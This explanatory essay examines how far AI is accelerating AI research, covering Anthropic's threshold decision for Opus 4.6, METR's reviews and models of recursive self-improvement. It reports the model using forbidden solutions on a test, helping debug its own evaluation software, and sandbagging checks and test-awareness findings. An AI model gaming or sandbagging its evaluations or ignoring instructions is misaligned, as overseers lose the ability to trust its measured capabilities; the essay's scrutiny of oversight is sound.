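Suppose a researcher spends 40% of a 40-hour week on coding. That is 16 hours, with 24 left for reading, planning experiments, interpreting results and meetings. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 1.6 hours. The week's work then takes 25.6 hours, and the researcher is 40/25.6 = 1.56 times as fast. Making coding instant would save only another 1.6 hours, and the speedup would reach its limit of 40/24, or 1.67, because the other 24 hours of work would remain.

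If the researcher needs four extra hours a week to review the code AI wrote, the speedup drops from 1.56 to 1.35.

In the example, tasks other than coding grow from 60% of the week to 94%, so any further speedup has to come mainly from them. Later in 2026, OpenAI described the same pattern in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It added that compute also limits progress, and might limit it more as the other bottlenecks shrink.

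### When AI takes over other parts of the job

But AI can also help with work other than coding. Under Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't help with limit the overall speedup, and the list of those tasks is getting shorter. Suppose AI also triples the speed of half of the researcher's other work, such as analyzing results and writing them up. Those 12 hours shrink to 4, the week's work takes 17.6 hours, and the speedup rises to 2.3.

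There are signs of this at Anthropic. In January Cherny was already using Claude Code to message colleagues who had not updated a shared spreadsheet. In June he said that Claude had begun looking through GitHub and X for ideas about what to build next, and that he often woke to find it had acted on some of them.

The formula also holds only if people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, and they probably won't. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort might test ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test, and so use plentiful programming in place of scarce judgment. The pre-training team's additional experiments may be an example. Compute limits how far this can go, because each experiment needs some.

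Employees' estimates of how much AI increased their output rose sharply as the models improved. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model they could already use internally. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI. In the example above, a fourfold increase would require AI to make all of the remaining 24 hours of work almost three times faster, even if it made coding ten times faster.

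Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers models up to Opus 4.6, warns that answers to such staff surveys are hard to calibrate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's merged production code.

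In September Anthropic published a measure of Claude's role in all its AI R&D work, not just coding. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal chat and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

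Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, when Krieger told his audience that it was writing effectively all the code for most of Anthropic's products. In August it led 26%. Claude graded its own role, so these figures are not an independent check, and dividing the work into tasks differently could change them.

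## Whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job

Anthropic's code percentages and staff estimates describe how much Claude helped people. Before releasing Opus 4.6, the company also had to decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

### The threshold and what crossing it would have required

Like OpenAI, Anthropic sets capability thresholds in its safety policy. The version in force on February 5 was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under it, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

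An entry-level researcher is more junior than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's threshold, but "fully automate" is a demanding standard. Anthropic explained in the system card that the model would have to stay competent over long projects, not just be able to do most of a junior researcher's short tasks.

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of a model's weights. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and higher numbers mean stricter safeguards.) Anthropic would also have had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals, meaning goals its makers did not intend, and explaining how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

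Anthropic already kept Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. When it released Opus 4.5, it had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and to meet the AI R&D-4 standard in each report. This let it comply with the policy without determining whether a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, five days after the model's release (Anthropic, 2026).

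Finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would therefore have changed little in practice. Much heavier requirements, including security against theft by governments, applied only at the next threshold, AI R&D-5, where AI dramatically speeds up AI progress.

### The automated tests

Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold, since a model that fails small research tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. A model that passes the tests may still be unable to do the job.

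The table shows the main results. The last column gives Anthropic's estimate of how long a person would need to reach the pass mark.

| Test | Opus 4.6's result | Pass mark | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing 45 of the harder faults in SWE-bench Verified | 21.24 fixed on average | 22.5 | Over 1 hour per fault |
| Speeding up low-level code for AI calculations | 190×, or 427× with an experimental harness | 100× | 1–8 hours |
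| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× | 4–8 hours |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions | 12 | 4 hours |
| Building software that helps a weaker model do a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 | 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 | – |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 65.83% of the complex tests | 90% | 40 hours |
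| Small-scale versions of Anthropic's own research tasks | 0.6124 | 0.6 | – |

Opus 4.6 passed so many of these tests that Anthropic considered most of them saturated and planned to drop them. Nearly all the pass marks represent a day's work or less, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that the model could do a job made up of projects lasting weeks.

Claude Opus 4.6's most striking score is its 427-fold speedup. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup on that test with 40 hours of expert work. The model passed that threshold only with an experimental harness, which more than doubled its result. Anthropic took this as a sign that its ordinary tools were limiting the model.

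For most of the tests, though, Anthropic reported the best of 30 attempts. This is cautious when the aim is to rule out an ability, but it overstates how well the model would do in daily work. On two parts of the low-level code test, Opus 4.6 also kept using solutions that the instructions had forbidden. Carlini's agents wrote a working compiler for C, a language with decades of public examples to learn from, but in Anthropic's compiler test the model had only a specification and test cases, and it failed a third of the complex tests.

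The test in the last row is the closest to a junior researcher's job. Opus 4.6 scored barely higher on it than Opus 4.5, which had already passed with 0.604. Anthropic acknowledged that the pass mark was partly a matter of judgment.

Anthropic also reviewed its own staff's use of Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. These failures could have been the strongest evidence because they came from the actual job, but the card gives no count or examples.

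### The survey of 16 employees

With the tests used up, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. Earlier surveys had focused on unusually heavy users of Claude, whose work may be easier than most to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its harness and tools. The employees answered as follows:

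- **Unlikely within three months:** 11
- **Likely within three months:** 3
- **Already possible:** 2

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or saying that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

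The employees' estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (twice as much work done) and a mean of 152%. The highest answers raise the mean considerably. If one person answered 700%, the other fifteen averaged about 115%. None of the employees thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, which weakens the case for dating the turning point to February 5.

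Employees commented that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", had trouble revising a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. It could not manage a week-long, loosely defined task by itself, and it did not understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. But several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job. With some guidance, it had sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day.

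These comments are more informative than the vote. They describe AI-assisted development, in which the model can do much of the work but can't replace a researcher because it still needs someone to steer it. They fit METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon, since a working week is more than three times as long.

Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. The final decision belonged to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and Amodei.

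### Objections to the survey

Noam Brown of OpenAI, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Mowshowitz all objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey. Brown works for a competitor, but that does not affect whether the objection is valid.

Anthropic had asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely, but in Mowshowitz's view, someone who sees a 10% chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold has not ruled it out. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic would have reported 0 out of 16.

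In another way, the question was stricter than the policy required. The threshold concerned what the model could do with current or near-future tools, but employees had to consider three months of further improvements. A confident no would have been reassuring, but employees could not record one on the form.

Anthropic did not publish the survey, but it showed the questions to METR, whose *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes parts of them. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and Anthropic told employees in the first sentence that their answers were a main input to the decision. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do.

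The follow-ups attracted the most suspicion. Anthropic mentioned contacting only the five people whose answers pointed toward the threshold. The other 11 could also have misunderstood the question, in the opposite direction, but nobody seems to have checked. Mowshowitz wondered whether the conversations had served to remind employees how important it was not to say yes. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

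METR did find one clear error. One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold, but Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been 15 noes and one missing answer.

The survey also covered only 16 people. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had answered no, a 95% confidence interval would still allow for about 17% of Anthropic's technical staff disagreeing. METR reasonably treated the sample size as a minor problem, since even a thousand answers to the same question could not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 49% one.

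Other critics worried about relying on the judgment of Anthropic's own employees. Mowshowitz reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI, saw clear potential for "groupthink and professional/social pressure" when employees decide whether their company's product needs more safeguards. Ó hÉigeartaigh was concerned that the checks were getting looser as the stakes rose, though he did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. He also warned against punishing Anthropic for disclosing more than its rivals. Wildeford wanted independent evaluators with real authority.

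Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, vouched for the employees' answers but agreed that the method would not suffice for later models. His assurance, which outsiders could not verify, helps with the worry about pressure but does not address the options missing from the form.

The strongest criticism came from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. He called the decision "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" and thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. The policy in force in February did not require a pause, since Anthropic had the necessary security and was about to publish the report. But Barnett was right that the standard of proof had changed. Under the October 2024 threshold, according to the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic was to assess a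 model "by performance on representative tasks". By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tasks Anthropic had chosen, and the company was relying on opinion instead.

None of this shows that the answer was wrong. Mowshowitz accepted that the model was close to the threshold but had not reached it. He agreed with the release, but he did not trust the same process to stop a more capable model.

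### What METR concluded

METR's review came three months after the release and covered a different document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). On February 24, Anthropic had replaced its policy with version 3.0, which requires regular reports on the risks from all its models. This report was the first, and it has a section on automated research and development. Anthropic worried that if AI could do nearly everything people do to advance a field, progress might become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or between people and AI.

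Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields because it was the field the company understood best. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". For the first claim, it again relied mainly on the survey.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review on May 8, the original and one updated to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research and that the risk was very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence.

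METR changed its mind because of its own testing of the model and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a whole field of research. This outside evidence about the model is good, but Anthropic could not have had it on February 5. METR therefore supported the company's conclusion but not the way the company had reached it.

METR also questioned the steps that did not depend on the survey. It thought AI research probably was an early indicator for other fields, but said Anthropic had given no argument for this. Its more important objection was that AI could be dangerous without fully automating anything. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, research might still speed up enormously. Such a model would not "fully automate" the work, but it would be very close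 to what people mean by recursive self-improvement with humans still involved.

METR recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an option for "very unlikely", such as a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, including algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute yields) and Anthropic's spending on different research inputs.

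The review was not fully independent because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR disclosed this arrangement and hoped to end it in future reviews. Anthropic removed nothing from the review.

### Opus 4.6 debugged the software that tested it

In the system card, Anthropic raised another problem with the automated tests. Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6, analyze the results and fix problems. OpenAI similarly used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to diagnose test results.

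Anthropic recognized that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its own abilities were measured. It judged the risk insignificant because models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and because it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence that the model could be trusted came from an evaluation process it had helped run.

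To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher then read its assessments of those it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging but conceded that a subtle case could easily have escaped this kind of check.

Outside testers might have provided an independent check, but they had very little time. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the model. Apollo Research found so many remarks about being tested in the model's output that it could not reach a formal assessment in the time available.

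The circularity matters less for the AI R&D-4 decision than it might seem, because that decision rested on the survey, not the software. A model trying to look harmless would have had a reason to lower its scores, yet Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. Ordinary mistakes are a more likely problem than sabotage. Anthropic warned that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and a bug in a grading program can distort a score. A Claude-based review of the test runs found grading failures and other faults, though Anthropic thought they did not affect the overall picture.

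The episode is also one of the few documented examples of Opus 4.6 contributing to its own development. People decided what to test and whether to release the model, while the model fixed the testing tools. Its help presumably allowed an earlier release but left people with a weaker understanding of the results.

### How the rule has changed

Nineteen days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the threshold it had worked hard to show the model had not reached. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing if they were not ready. Version 3.0 relies more on published goals and risk reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been free to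 revise the policy.

A model meets the new threshold for AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. The October 2024 policy had used nearly the same measure as an alternative to the entry-level researcher standard. The new threshold deals with METR's objection, because AI could double the pace of progress while people still did some of the work.

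Readers soon noticed that the wording of version 3.0 was ambiguous. It could have meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling how much researchers get done. In April, Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of AI progress. The median employee in the February survey already felt twice as productive with Opus 4.6. If those estimates were accurate, the model would have met the looser version of the threshold before Anthropic introduced it.

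Oversight has become somewhat stronger. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the next report, from August, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

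Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. For the same reason, the November decision does not overturn the February verdict on Opus 4.6.

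## Whether each release makes the next one come faster

Anthropic's newer threshold is two years of AI progress in one year. Cowen's column was also about the pace of progress, but he judged it by the release dates of OpenAI's coding models.

### Cowen's schedule

OpenAI announced the previous Codex model in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), dated December 18, and GPT-5.3-Codex followed 49 days later. Cowen compared this with earlier gaps of six months or even a year. At the new rate, he wrote, OpenAI could easily manage four major updates in a year. He expected the models to update themselves faster still after one or two more rounds. By the third update of the year, he wrote, the next might take only a month, and OpenAI might then keep releasing one a month. He estimated that improvement might become five to ten times faster, depending on the numbers one chose.

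Cowen did not show how he got that multiple, but the gaps between releases give a similar figure. Going from one release every six months to one a month is a sixfold increase, and going from one a year to one a month is twelvefold. Either figure describes the pace of improvement only if each monthly model improves on the last by as much as the half-yearly or yearly models did.

Cowen's baseline was also out of date. GPT-5.2-Codex came out only 29 days after the model it built on, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released on November 19. The gap that impressed him was 20 days longer than that.

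Cowen thought the need for human guidance limited how fast releases could come, so he did not expect the gaps between them to shrink forever. He listed several sources of delay, including legal approval, safety testing, energy, compute, marketing plans, data preparation and fitting the model into products.

### Adding up the gaps

Mowshowitz complained that Cowen had not added up his own series of gaps between releases. If each gap is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many releases fit into a finite time. Mowshowitz thought Cowen's numbers implied a singularity in 2027, a point at which progress would in theory become infinitely fast.

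Suppose the first gap is 2 months and each later gap is *r* times the one before, with *r* below 1. The total time *T* is

*T* = 2 + 2*r* + 2*r*² + 2*r*³ + … = 2 / (1 − *r*)

The formula works because multiplying the whole series by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *T* − *rT* = 2. If each gap is half the last, the gaps add up to 4 months. If each is 80% of the last, they add up to 10 months, which would have put the singularity on December 5, 2026, counting from February 5. A date in 2027 would require *r* to be between about 0.82 and 0.91, so each gap would only need to be 9% to 18% shorter than the one before.

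The gaps between releases in Cowen's schedule don't add up to a finite total, because they settle at one month. But he expected faster releases because better models would speed up the work on their successors, and that reason still applies once releases are monthly. Only the delays on his list could keep the gaps at one month.

A small fixed delay is enough. Suppose that *d* months of every gap never shrink, however good the models get, and only the rest of the gap does. Then *n* releases take

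*T* = *dn* + (2 − *d*)(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

The part with *rⁿ* still approaches a limit, but *dn* grows with every release, so the total no longer converges. The table uses a fixed delay of half a month.

| Each gap as a share of the last (*r*) | Infinitely many releases, no fixed delay | 10 releases, half-month delay | 100 releases, half-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 53 months |
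| 0.8 | 10 months | 12 months | 58 months |
| 0.9 | 20 months | 15 months | 65 months |

With the delay, the gaps between releases shrink toward half a month and level off there, which would still mean 24 releases a year. So Cowen's limits could prevent a singularity but still allow a great acceleration.

Even without any delay, infinitely many releases would not necessarily produce infinite ability. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement, as in the objection to Good's argument.

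### Would the delays last?

Mowshowitz's best argument is that a company doesn't have to release a model to use it. Lawyers and marketing plans delay customers' access, but the company's researchers can already be using the new model to build the next one. He added that safety testing seemed to be down to a few days and mostly automated.

The timing of access to Anthropic's next big model supports his view. Anthropic's research staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 but gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement.

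But some delays come from outside the company. On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. Access returned on July 1. Cowen's list didn't include governments, and automating a company's legal department wouldn't remove this kind of delay. A similar order could also slow the internal work if it covered a company's foreign employees.

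Mowshowitz also argued that sufficiently advanced AI would soon get past any human bottleneck. That may be true of an AI near the end of the series, but it can't by itself explain how the series gets there, because the early models still face the existing delays. The argument is stronger if each model removes part of the remaining delay. If the delay also shrinks by a constant proportion with each model, the total time becomes finite again.

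The disagreement is therefore about whether any part of the cycle has a minimum length. Paperwork probably doesn't have much of one. Training runs and large experiments might, because they take time on chips, and a better idea for the next model shortens that time only if it reduces the amount of calculation. A company can shorten its training runs, but it then usually gets a smaller improvement from each.

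### The release record

After ten months, there are enough releases to compare with the forecasts. The table lists the main models from both companies, with the number of days since the previous one.

| Anthropic's Opus models | Released | Gap in days | OpenAI's models | Released | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | – | GPT-5.2-Codex | Dec 18, 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 49 |
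| Opus 4.7 | Apr 16 | 70 | GPT-5.4 | Mar 5 | 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 42 | GPT-5.5 | Apr 23 | 49 |
| Opus 5 | Jul 24 | 57 | GPT-5.6 | July | 69–99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Sep 22 | 60 | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3 | 34–64 |

The Opus dates come from Anthropic, and the date for GPT-6 Astra comes from AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, a software vendor's blog post.

Mowshowitz gave the gap before Opus 4.6 as "less than two months", but it was 73 days. His figure does fit the two Codex models. He also wrote that it would be surprising if it took more than two months to get to at least Opus 4.7, which came out after 70 days, 11 days past the two-month mark. In his defense, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview, a stronger model, internally before the two months were up.

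The gaps between Opus releases got shorter overall, from an average of about 72 days for the first two to 53 for the last three. If they had shrunk by a steady proportion from 73 days to 60, each would have been about 95% of the one before, and an infinite series of releases would fit into about four years from November 2025. But five gaps are far too few to establish such a trend, and they have been getting longer since the 42-day gap before Opus 4.8.

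OpenAI sped up briefly and then slowed down. GPT-5.4 came 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, matching the monthly pace Cowen had expected later. But the two gaps between releases from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra averaged 66 or 67 days, longer than the gap Cowen wrote about. When Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* said OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Cowen's cautious forecast of four major updates in a year came true in seven months. He was wrong that releases would then become monthly, since at least 34 days passed between the third update and the fourth.

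These counts depend heavily on which models are included. Counting GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, as an update would give a gap of seven days between OpenAI's releases. Adding Anthropic's Fable models of June 9, September 1 and November 9 to its Opus series makes the average gap fall from 62 days before the end of May to 33 days after it. The pace seems to double mostly because Anthropic began selling a second line of large models.

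Some of the extra releases were cheaper models, not more capable ones. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price, and Opus 5.5 as level with Fable 5.1 on most work. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price per token. Cheaper models can help research by letting a company run more agents, but they don't extend what AI can do.

Capability gains also vary from one release to the next. On Epoch AI's capability score, Opus 4.6 was 4 points above Opus 4.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored only 1 point more than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 came after the shortest gap in the Opus series and Opus 4.6 after the longest, but the gain per day was smaller for Opus 4.8. A difference of a point or two could be noise, but the comparison shows why a shorter gap doesn't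 have to mean faster progress.

### Ball's scenarios for efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is a better guide to research progress than release dates, because it measures how much capability researchers get from the same compute. Ball used it to describe what automation might do, starting from Amodei's statement that a lab's human-led research improves efficiency by roughly 400% a year through many small gains in model design, training data and infrastructure.

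Ball then imagined a lab with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for such gains while 200 investigate entirely new approaches. If AI gave the lab ten times as many researchers, and the gains grew in proportion, the yearly improvement would be 4,000%. He thought this unlikely, because the human researchers might have been finding most of the useful gains already. In that case, automation might only double the rate, to 800%, or raise it by a fifth, to 480%. In his most pessimistic case, there are no extra gains to find, and AI finds the same ones sooner.

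A 400% gain makes something five times as good, but Ball also describes Amodei's figure as a model "4 times better" for the same compute, which would be a 300% gain. The table shows both readings.

| Ball's yearly figure | Read as a percentage gain | Read as a multiplier | Years of ordinary progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400% | 5× | 4× | 1 |
| 480% | 5.8× | 4.8× | 1.1 |
| 800% | 9× | 8× | 1.4–1.5 |
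| 4,000% | 41× | 40× | 2.3–2.7 |

The last column matters more than the slip. Efficiency gains multiply, so two ordinary years at 4× give 4 × 4 = 16×, not 8×. A lab that achieved 8× in one year would have made a year and a half of ordinary progress, since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. Doubling the pace would take 16× a year, or 25× on the percentage reading.

So in Ball's most extreme scenario, with ten times as many researchers and no diminishing returns, efficiency would improve less than three times as fast. To reach even Cowen's lowest figure, a fivefold pace, efficiency would have to rise about a thousandfold in a year (4⁵ = 1,024). Progress also depends on training compute, which has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If compute kept growing 4-fold a year while efficiency grew 40-fold, their product would grow 160-fold instead of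 the usual 16-fold, equivalent to about 1.8 years of ordinary progress in one year.

Ball warned that outsiders might not notice even a real acceleration. He compared the public to someone on a sidewalk watching one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference would be enormous to the driver, but both cars would look extremely fast to the bystander.

### Lossy self-improvement

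Ball also pointed out that if compute stayed scarce, people would still have to argue over which research got it, and he thought this would be much harder to automate than coding. In March 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a fuller argument based on this and other obstacles.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, Lambert accepted that models were already improving themselves and expected rapid progress in 2026. But he argued that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each bringing a bigger improvement than the last, without losing efficiency. He expected friction to break all of these assumptions, so that models would be central to AI development without causing a fast takeoff.

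Part of the friction is that AI is best at research with a single target. An agent can run experiments on its own to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. Lambert thought that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training came from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which takes a different skill from optimizing one number. Lambert remembered similar excitement during his PhD about AutoML, software that searched for better model designs automatically, but AutoML never changed his job.

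Lambert also expected each additional agent to help less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents working in parallel, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents running similar models also tend to produce similar ideas. He thought models that assigned the tasks themselves would soon run into the same problem.

The last obstacle he described is money. Agents can test small optimizations that cost less than $1 million a day, but he doubted that any company would let them control billions of dollars' worth of compute from start to finish. He called this a fairly small source of friction, but one that better models would never remove.

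Lambert's argument is strongest where he distinguishes a process that has become faster from one that keeps getting faster. When AI helps engineers use their chips more fully, the company gets a fixed improvement in how many experiments it can run. In Mowshowitz's series, this would shorten the next gap between releases, and later gaps would stay at that shorter length.

He is too strict in requiring a loop without losses. A loop can lose something at every turn and still accelerate if the remaining feedback is strong enough. Whether progress will look "more linear than exponential", as he forecasts, also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's score rises by roughly the same number of points each time compute multiplies by a given factor, so steady exponential growth in compute produces a straight line. METR's time horizons have been growing exponentially, so linear growth there would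 be a sharp slowdown.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Lambert called the time needed to run experiments one of the final bottlenecks. Experiments already use most of AI companies' research compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product, and 10% to the final training of released models.

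If AI gives a company a hundred times as many researchers but no extra chips, how much research speeds up depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Research could speed up a lot if the larger team can choose its experiments better, design smaller ones or find mistakes before running them. But if every good idea needs a test at nearly full scale, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

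Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how readily a company can replace one input with another when their relative prices change. They fitted two versions of their model, but the results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Compute for experiments becomes less of a limit as the total supply grows if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but not if experiments must keep up with the largest ones.

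### A condition for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines these effects in one model. Its nine authors, who include Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

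The basic model needs only a few symbols:

- ***A*** is algorithmic efficiency. If researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, *A* doubles.
- ***Ȧ*** ("A-dot") is how much *A* increases per unit of time.
- ***C*** is the capability of the AI models, which depends on *A* and on the compute used for training.
- ***ε*(*X*, *Y*)** is the elasticity of *X* with respect to *Y*, which is the percentage by which *X* rises when *Y* rises by 1% and everything else that directly affects *X* stays the same.

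Progress accelerates by itself if

*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

The first term describes how past discoveries affect new ones without help from AI. Known methods can make further discoveries easier, but researchers may have used up the easy ideas. The product describes the loop through AI, in which higher efficiency makes models more capable by *ε*(*C*, *A*) and more capable models speed up discovery by *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*).

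In a made-up case, the first term is 0.4, *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) is 0.5 and *ε*(*C*, *A*) is 0.8. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. When efficiency rises by 1%, the amount of new progress rises by only 0.8%, so the percentage growth rate gradually falls. If better models raised *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) to 0.9, the sum would be 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and the growth rate would rise.

This condition is stricter than the one in Yudkowsky's reactor, where a *k* above 1 meant exponential growth. In this case, a sum of exactly 1 already gives exponential growth, and a larger sum makes growth faster than exponential.

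The sum, *E*, also gives a better version of Mowshowitz's series, one that counts doublings of efficiency instead of releases. If *E* stays constant and the outside inputs stay fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. At *E* = 0.8, each takes 15% longer. At *E* = 1.12, each takes 8% less time, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes only about 12.5 times as long as the first. The equations therefore lead to a singularity if *E* stays above 1, but *E* is unlikely to stay constant for long.

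### Is AI past that point?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues introduce *R*, the total research effort from people, AI researchers and compute for experiments. They assume that AI speeds up discovery only by adding to *R*, which lets them rewrite the condition as

[*ε*(*Ȧ*, *R*) / (1 − *ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*))] × *ε*(*R*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

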